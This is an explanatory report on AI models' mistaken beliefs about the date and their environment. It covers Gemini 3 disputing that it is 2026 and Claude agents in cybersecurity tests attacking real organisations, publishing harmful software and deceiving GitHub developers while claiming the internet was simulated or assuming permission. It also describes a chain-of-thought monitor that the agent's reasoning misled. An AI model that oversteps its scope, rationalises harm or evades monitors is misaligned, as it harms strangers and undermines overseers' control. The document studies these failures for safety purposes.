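It is hard to say what the model believed here. It answered as though the year were 2026, and jefftk found that it nearly always got to a reasonable answer. But in its chain of thought, the model treated 2026 as a hypothetical it should play along with. By the definition used so far, a belief guides what a system does, and in these conversations the model acted mostly on the hypothetical it had accepted. A test that scored only the answers would have found little wrong, though the model spent much of its reasoning working out which world it was in.

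The disbelief gets in the way of other work, such as writing software. Zvi's *AI #148* quotes Dean Ball, who found that his biggest difficulty in programming with Gemini 3 was getting it to recognise that Gemini 3 exists. To write code that calls other models, a model needs their current names, and its own name is necessarily newer than most of its training data.

### Where the disbelief comes from

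Blair guessed that Google had used too many test-like tasks in reinforcement learning, and that this left the model expecting a test everywhere. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran experiments to find the cause and published their results in June 2026. They measured what they call date confusion by giving a Gemini model 800 prompts to summarise documents dated 2026.

The researchers took copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash, not yet fine-tuned, and fine-tuned them on the same 10,000 prompts from the training data of an open model called Olmo 3, varying only the example responses. The model trained on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion, but the one trained on the original responses in Olmo's data did not. Tests using responses from two other developers' models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, supported the same conclusion.

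All of these copies had the same outdated knowledge because they shared the same pretraining, but only some had been fine-tuned to dispute the date. An old cutoff explains why a model does not expect the year to be 2026, but not why it disputes the date when told.

The result also counts against Blair's guess, as does a companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The post compares finished Gemini models with versions that had pretraining and fine-tuning on example responses but no reinforcement learning. Both scored similarly on a range of safety tests, including one that measured how often a model noticed it was being evaluated. This doesn't completely rule out reinforcement learning as the cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had been through it before writing the example responses and could have passed on a habit it acquired there.

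The researchers then tried to remove the confusion. Only a small part of the 10,000 prompts mentioned dates. Using Gemini's responses for just those prompts was enough to cause the confusion, and using Olmo's responses for just those prompts was enough to prevent it. Yet deleting the date prompts had almost no effect. The researchers think the habit fits the rest of Gemini's manner, so the other examples bring it back when no examples about dates counteract it.

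To fix this, developers should therefore write good examples of handling dates rather than remove the bad ones. Deleting false posts about the Australian bushfires had worked about as well as correcting them, but in that case the model had no other source for the falsehood.

The trait may not be specific to Google's models. A reader ran a quick comparison and found that Google's open Gemma models disputed dates only a little more than a Qwen model did.

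### Measuring how a model updates

Researchers can test whether a model follows Bayes' rule without knowing any right answers. A learner that follows it can't expect its own belief to move in a particular direction. Suppose it gives a claim 70 per cent, and the next piece of evidence will either raise that to 90 or lower it to 40. It must then expect the rise with a probability of 60 per cent, so that the average stays at 70. If it expected to end up higher on average, it should already be higher. In symbols, with $p_0$ for the belief before the evidence and $p_1$ for the belief after,

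$$\mathbb{E}[p_1\mid p_0]=p_0.$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns the property into a test. For many questions, it compares the belief a model expresses straight away with the one it expresses after long reasoning or after engaging with outside evidence. It then fits the line

$$p_1-p_0=a+b\,p_0$$

and takes the slope $b$ as the score. A positive slope means that beliefs which start high tend to rise and beliefs which start low tend to fall, so the model becomes more certain of whatever it thought at first. If claims that start at 80 per cent end at 86 on average, and claims that start at 20 end at 14, the slope is $0.12/0.6=0.2$. The paper calls this belief entrenchment.

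The score can be computed without knowing the correct answers, so it is useful for forecasts and disputed questions. But it would not have detected Karpathy's problem. A model that stays 99.9 per cent confident whatever evidence it is shown never updates, so its slope is zero, the same as a perfect Bayesian's.

A positive slope can also arise when a model uses evidence well but starts out too cautious. Suppose it gives 60 per cent to claims that are true 80 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent to claims that are true 20 per cent of the time. It then reads evidence that settles each claim correctly. Its average belief moves from 60 to 80 in the first group and from 40 to 20 in the second, which gives a slope of 2. The equation above holds for what the learner itself expects, and real results match those expectations only if its first beliefs are calibrated. The score is therefore most informative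 alongside a calibration check on questions with known answers.

### Giving way too easily

A model can also change its answer without good reason. The review that reprints Karpathy's story criticises Gemini 3, which was stubborn about the year, for being too willing to reverse itself. Both faults can appear in a single reply. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, another thread on Google's forum, the model blamed dates in 2025 on a faulty clock on a user's machine. When he objected, it apologised and told him he was "absolutely right", but still described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

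If a model counts each repetition of a claim as new evidence, repetition makes it more likely to give way. Suppose a model has odds of 99 to 1 against a claim, and a user is three times as likely to assert the claim if it is true than if it is false. The user's first assertion brings the odds down to 33 to 1 against, so the model should give the claim a probability of about 3 per cent. Four more assertions add almost no evidence, because a user who was mistaken the first time would probably repeat the claim. A model that tripled the odds in favour of the claim each time would multiply them by $3^5=243$ and give the claim a probability of 71 per cent. It would be counting one source as five, the reverse of the mistake about the articles, in which a model treated separate sources as the work of one hoaxer.

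*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) sets out a way to measure such changes over longer stretches of text. The researchers ask a model what it believes, and separately have it choose an action, which it carries out by calling a software tool. They do this once with an empty context and again after the context has filled up, and call any change in the distribution of answers a belief shift:

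$$p(y\mid x,\varnothing)\to p(y\mid x,c).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $c$ the accumulated text. The same comparison applies to actions. In some conditions another agent deliberately tries to change the model's position, while in others the model just reads or does research for a task.

Measuring actions as well as statements is a strength of the design, since Gemini's apology differed so much from its belief. The design also covers shifts that no user intended. But a shift isn't necessarily a fault, because a model should change its mind when it reads good evidence, as Gemini did when Karpathy turned on the search tool. To judge whether a shift was justified, somebody has to decide how much weight the added text deserved. That is easy for the date and much harder for a political or moral question.

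### How far to trust a tool

Search and clocks can correct an outdated belief only if the model consults them. In *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, also on Google's forum, Gemini 2.5 told a user that checks against the New York Times, the Associated Press and a time website all confirmed the date as 20 June 2024. The tool may have returned old copies of the pages, or the model may have invented the checks. Gemini also counted its failure to open a link with a later date as confirmation, although a link can fail for many reasons.

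Trusting every search result would be no better. The chatbots that repeated Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax relied on a single page. A chatbot should trust a result according to how hard it would be to fake. One person can publish a page about a hot-dog contest in 20 minutes, but nobody could change the date on thousands of unconnected news sites, and computer clocks are rarely wrong by a year.

One reader of jefftk's post wondered whether Gemini's suspicion was a side effect of training it to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Many such attacks work by getting a model to accept something strange about its situation. Google DeepMind's experiments don't test this idea, but a model trained to doubt strange text can easily come to doubt true news as well.

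### What developers do about it in 2026

The simplest remedy is newer data. 9to5Google reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash moved the cutoff from January 2025 to March 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation confirms the date. But a single date can mislead. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* documentation, that model's cutoff is also March 2026, but its knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. Such a model could be up to date on a recent election and still treat an old version of some software as the latest.

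Claude models had a similar problem. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the cutoff for two of its 4.6 models. Yet the system prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, seven months before the cutoff. The programmer Simon Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny it, partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Knowing that claim was false made the true claim that he won in 2024 look false too. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026.

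System prompts are the other common remedy. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Willison (2026), describes how Anthropic suspended access to two models in June 2026 to comply with export controls and restored it on 1 July. It also states that these events came after the model's training data, that the model knows about them only from this notice, and that it should search for newer information when it can. This is close to what a well-reasoned estimate requires, because the model gets the news, the reason it doesn't remember it, and a warning that the notice will go out of date. Anthropic also updates older models this way, and the prompt on its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* page includes information about Opus 4.7's successors.

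These notices reach only some users. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that the updates apply to its website and apps but not to its API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Those companies have to supply the date and any news themselves. Google offers its customers wording for this, which the website Tabbit reproduces. The wording tells Gemini 3 Flash to follow the date provided when it searches, adds "Remember it is 2026 this year", and gives the cutoff as January 2025. From these two dates, a model can work out that it has missed at least 11 months of news.

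Supplying the date did not correct Gemini 3 Pro, which treated it as a sign of a test. A reader's comment on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposes training models to expect a gap between their training data and the present, by teaching them that search results will someday surprise them as much as they would surprise a person who had spent months in a cave. Google DeepMind's experiment gives this some support, since better example responses to a small set of prompts about dates prevented the confusion.

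## An agent that took the real internet for a simulation

Gemini 3 suspected that real search results were part of a test, but it usually gave a reasonable answer anyway. In 2026, Claude models made a similar mistake and attacked real organisations while Anthropic was measuring how well they could break into computers. The models were working as agents, which means they worked through long tasks on their own, using software tools to run commands and read the results.

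Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers the first three cases. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret piece of information on the computers of a made-up company. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, and one model also released harmful software to the public.

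Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks to measure the models' full abilities. It found the three cases by searching 141,006 past runs. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious. Other companies had similar accidents. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI models that Irregular was testing broke into a real website because it had the same name as the fictional target.

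### From doubt to certainty

Claude Mythos 5's run worries Anthropic most. The model took about 1,880 actions over many hours. It reached the real internet at about action 30, and by action 70 it had decided to publish harmful software to solve the exercise. At action 81, it noted in its chain of thought that a website's defences against bots looked like those of the real internet. At the next action, it reasoned that its plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, on the real internet. It then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

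According to Anthropic's first report, the model took the internet for a simulation because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates (digital documents used to verify a site's identity), and because the date on the computers was in 2026. Neither was good evidence, since the certificates were genuine and a simulation running in 2026 would normally show the same date as the real internet. The date would seem suspicious only to a model that assumed, as Gemini 3 did, that the present is roughly when its training data ended.

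The model never properly reconsidered its belief that it was in a simulation. When automated scanners at real security companies installed its software, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. An elaborate enough simulation would look like the real internet, so the model could explain away each sign of realism, much as Gemini 3 explained away Karpathy's articles. It didn't run systematic tests to find out where it was, although it could have.

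### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence at all. It showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the preceding text, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the run itself, the model clearly labelled only about 1 per cent that way in its chain of thought. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

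The copies had to answer the question, while nobody asked the model during the run. That matters little, because when the model took a position in the run, it chose "simulated" more than 98 per cent of the time. More importantly, the copies hadn't seen the false instructions, which said the exercise had no internet access. Those instructions gave the model a reason to think a website was simulated, so part of the gap is reasonable.

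The false instructions don't explain how the model's answers changed over time, though. Anthropic paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model said they might most often near the beginning, in about 88 per cent of answers, shortly after it committed to its plan. The rate was still around 60 per cent at action 170, but it fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and later to almost zero, where it remained when the model published the software. If the instructions had caused the error, the model should have been most confident of a simulation at the start and less confident as the evidence against it built up.

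The admissions returned near the end, when their rate jumped from near zero to about 40 per cent, then settled at about 30. The jump came after the second compaction, a step in which the software replaces older text with a summary because a long run doesn't fit in the model's context. The weights were the same throughout, so the model's stated belief seems to have depended heavily on how its context described the situation.

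### Answers that change with the question

The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. It admitted harm 13 per cent of the time just after a dangerous action and 17 per cent of the time after a harmless one, but that difference is too small to conclude much from.

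Sometimes the model conceded a small chance of real harm, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and claimed to be certain that the environment was simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When Anthropic pointed out that the model had also said it wouldn't take the same step against a real target, it called the 5 per cent a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

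The agent received no new evidence about the target between those two answers. The only change was that 5 per cent had become awkward to defend. A system reporting a settled belief would have repeated the number and then either defended taking the risk or stopped.

Still, the way a person questions a model can shape its answer. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different reply from a pointed question about the real internet. Interrupting a run to ask about harm also gives the model a reason to think about harm, so its answer may not match what it would have represented otherwise.

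### Changing the evidence

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the model's actions change. In a method called resampling, Anthropic restarted the run from chosen points, edited the text the model had just received, and sampled what the model did next. Another model supplied the tool results, so the restarted runs couldn't affect anything real.

Anthropic varied the evidence at action 58, when the model was only exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. At action 67, adding signs of a real system raised the share of responses stating that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model took actions outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system, a simulated one or neither. At action 58, it did so between 74 and 89 per cent of the time, again with no clear effect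 from the evidence.

Anthropic then added a line stating that the system was on the public internet and wasn't a replica. After that, the model never released the software by its original route, but in 22 per cent of the restarted runs it looked for a simulated place to publish the software.

These results seem to conflict, since the model carried on despite strong evidence that the target was real but stopped when told so plainly. One explanation is that a model can say the target "might be real" while still thinking it unlikely. Suppose the added signs raised its probability of a real target from 2 to 20 per cent, and that it stops only above 50 per cent. It would then mention the possibility far more often but act as before, and stop only when a line of text stated that the target was real. On this account, the model does act on its beliefs, and its fault is accepting a one-in-five chance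 of attacking strangers.

### Error, excuse or indifference

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents changed over six weeks. In July, it wrote that the models had acted under a "false belief", and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as intended. By 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described motivated reasoning and recklessness. In the September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now calls selectively interpreting evidence to justify an action "biased reasoning".

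Some of the evidence still supports a sincere error. The instructions were false, and the model had good reason to trust them. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. The model also stopped its planned action when the text was unambiguous. If it had been completely indifferent to whether its victims were real, the unambiguous text should have made no difference.

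Rationalisation explains the changing answers better than honest confusion does. An honest but confused reasoner would sometimes move towards the right answer when questioned, but this model moved mostly towards whatever allowed it to continue. There are also hints that the model was indifferent to whether the environment was real. In five places, it responded to signs of realism by noting in its chain of thought that the next step would work either way. None of these steps was harmful, so the model may only have been practical.

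Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model hadn't put into words. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in a paragraph of text. For 44 of the 234 actions where the chain of thought called the environment simulated, the description indicated that it was real. A second tool compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar control sentences.

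Anthropic accepts that this is weak evidence. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and to interpret its 19 per cent figure, we would need to know how often it gives the same description when the model really is in a simulation. The tool also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but that description fits any model writing out an argument for continuing, whether or not the model believes the argument.

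On balance, the results fit an explanation in which a false instruction gave the model a loosely held belief that the internet was simulated, and the model discounted contrary evidence because accepting it would have meant giving up the task. The belief guided some of the model's conduct, since a clear enough correction changed what it did. But recklessness must also be part of the explanation, because a careful agent would have stopped long before it was sure the internet was real.

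### A model that found its mistake

A second model in the incidents, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, did investigate. Its target shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model reached the real internet while searching for it. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then attacked strangers' systems, believing they were other competitors' targets.

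Its evidence was more mixed than Mythos 5's. Some certificates matched the genuine ones exactly, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. Separate copies of the model classified 66 per cent of these observations as signs of a real system. During the run, the model labelled 31 per cent as real, 38 per cent as simulated and 24 per cent as ambiguous. In 75 per cent of Anthropic's replays of this period, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion wasn't a chance result.

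Hundreds of actions later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a cautiously hopeful sign that more advanced models might respond better. But when Anthropic repeatedly restarted the run from the moment of recognition and let it continue for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of cases, which made the original decision to stop look more like luck.

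If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time and within 400 actions about 90 per cent of the time. But if whatever kept it going the first time also kept it going later, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

This model's behaviour depended on its belief more clearly than Mythos 5's did. It always backed off when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never did when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one. It was also more candid when questioned about its earlier reasoning. It always admitted at least some bias, and in 28 per cent of answers it changed its mind and concluded that the environment was real.

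Even so, it tended to continue the task. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

### A real target and an assumed permission

Claude Opus 4.7 didn't think it was in a simulation. After failing to solve its exercise by the intended route, it searched more widely and found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic asked whether this was a real operating company, it said yes 89 per cent of the time and was otherwise unsure. But it also said yes 75 per cent of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system.

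The model's false belief was about permission. When Anthropic asked it to divide its confidence between explanations, it gave an average of 47 per cent to the company being real and having an arrangement with the organisers, and 25 per cent to the company being real and having no connection to the exercise. It questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that it had no such permission.

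As one would expect, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. With an added record showing that the business was years old, 67 per cent of responses acted against the target, compared with 69 per cent without it. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted reduced the share to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those responses only read information. A message from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

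In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It used a command to end the task, but another misconfiguration kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also attacked a stranger's system. In its chain of thought, the model never described the environment as simulated, but it nearly always treated the systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

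### An agent that thought the website was real

All four cases began with a false statement about internet access. In a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the access was deliberate. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

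In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the developers of a public software project on GitHub. According to Herald Business, the model at first thought that the entire internet might be simulated. When the services it used responded like real ones, it decided that the year was probably 2026 and that GitHub was probably real. It kept targeting the project even after noting that the consequences would also be real.

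The agent had therefore corrected the error that Mythos 5 never corrected in Anthropic's exercise. But according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. A model can give up one claim about its situation and keep a narrower one that permits the same action. AISI couldn't determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

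AISI returned to the question in October with *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the exercise as a simulation and either let the model continue or asked it about its targets. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often gave unsound reasons for thinking the targets were simulated. The investigation found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

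The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports their finding that none of the model's invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the targets were real. This is hard to reconcile with honest confusion, because a reasoner that merely found the question difficult should make some mistakes in both directions.

### Momentum

A model is harder to stop if it has kept working after a reminder of the task's limits. Anthropic tested this on the first Mythos 5 run by inserting a message, near points where the model took harmful actions, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time when the message was the last thing in the context, 55 per cent when one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, and 40 per cent when three turns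 did.

The reminder was still in the context three turns later, and nothing had revoked it, but by then the model gave more weight to its own recent actions. Anthropic calls this momentum and suspects it also biased how the model read new evidence. It resembles the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own choices as evidence about the world.

Anthropic found much the same when it replayed the AISI incident. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the researchers added to the model's notes, before the attack began, that its actions might harm real people. This reduced the share of replays in which it started the attack from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the researchers inserted evidence that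 it was dealing with real developers. The model seems to have concluded from its progress notes that somebody had already approved its approach.

AISI's researchers repeatedly edited the summary of the model's earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate didn't fall. Timing may explain the difference from Anthropic's result. A summary of work already done gives the model a course to continue, while Anthropic's most effective edit came before the attack had started. The wording may matter too, since a warning about harm bears more directly on what to do than a fact about who the target is.

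### Where the habit may come from

Developers train agents mostly in simulations, so a model that concludes during reinforcement learning that a website is fake is normally right. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain. This tendency would mislead them on the real internet, much as KataGo's win estimates may be accurate when it plays itself but wrong when an opponent attacks the ring.

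Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes used the same excuse during training. In about 0.025 per cent of its reinforcement learning episodes, it took a reckless or dishonest action and called it acceptable because the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card and reasoned that it was only in a sandbox.

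But this behaviour became rarer as training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have reinforced it directly. In the tasks where it was most common, Claude Opus 5 also had a higher estimated rate late in training than Mythos 5 (0.21 per cent against 0.14), although Opus 5 behaved better in later tests. Anthropic hasn't identified a single root cause.

### Instructions and a way out

The easiest safeguard is to stop giving agents false information. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. If an agent is told "You do not have internet access" and then finds the internet, it can conclude either that the statement was wrong or that the internet is fake, and neither conclusion settles what it should do next. "You should not access the internet" still applies whatever the agent finds,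 so the agent can follow it without working out whether its environment is real.

Better instructions would probably have helped Opus 4.7 most, because it responded strongly to signs that it lacked permission. They are less certain to keep working on Mythos 5, which could override a reminder within a few turns. Repeating the limits just before each risky action might work better, but Anthropic's experiment tested only single reminders.

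Agents also need an acceptable way to fail, because an agent that must find a target has a motive to believe that one exists. Anthropic restarted the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns of its target going down every time. Without that option, when Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model read the evidence correctly and left the real systems alone, but it always began searching for another target that might be simulated.

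An agent's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it as well as the agent itself, which makes monitoring that reasoning a less reliable protection. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors built to block attempts to leave a test environment reliably caught these cases.

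### Training models to accept failure

Anthropic has also tried to train the bias away. In some of its training tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts this and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

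A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it on a wider range of these tasks. Another model then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated situations on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was about 5.2 for the saved copy, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the added training. The improvement is substantial, but all three scores come from simulations.

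Anthropic also compared eight models in two simulated versions of the incidents. In one, a model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope, and a run counted as severely harmful if the model, for example, deceived a person or broke into a stranger's system. In the other, a model couldn't complete its tasks without probing or breaking the boundary of its test environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary |
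|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

On severely harmful actions, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than most of the older models. Anthropic emphasises how much better they did than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 did unusually badly. Biased reasoning doesn't fully explain the severely harmful actions. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on Anthropic's scale for biased reasoning, slightly better than Opus 4.7, but it took such actions almost four times as often.

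These rates are hard to apply to the real world. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A lower rate could mean that training worked, or that the models behaved better because they noticed the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since Mythos 5 gave the same justification when its environment was real.

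An outside investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, may help. METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's cases, with access to transcripts from beyond the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement reported in September runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic also now routinely tests for the behaviour. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the documentation for Anthropic's next model, lists a section on the tendency to publish harmful content to public software registries.
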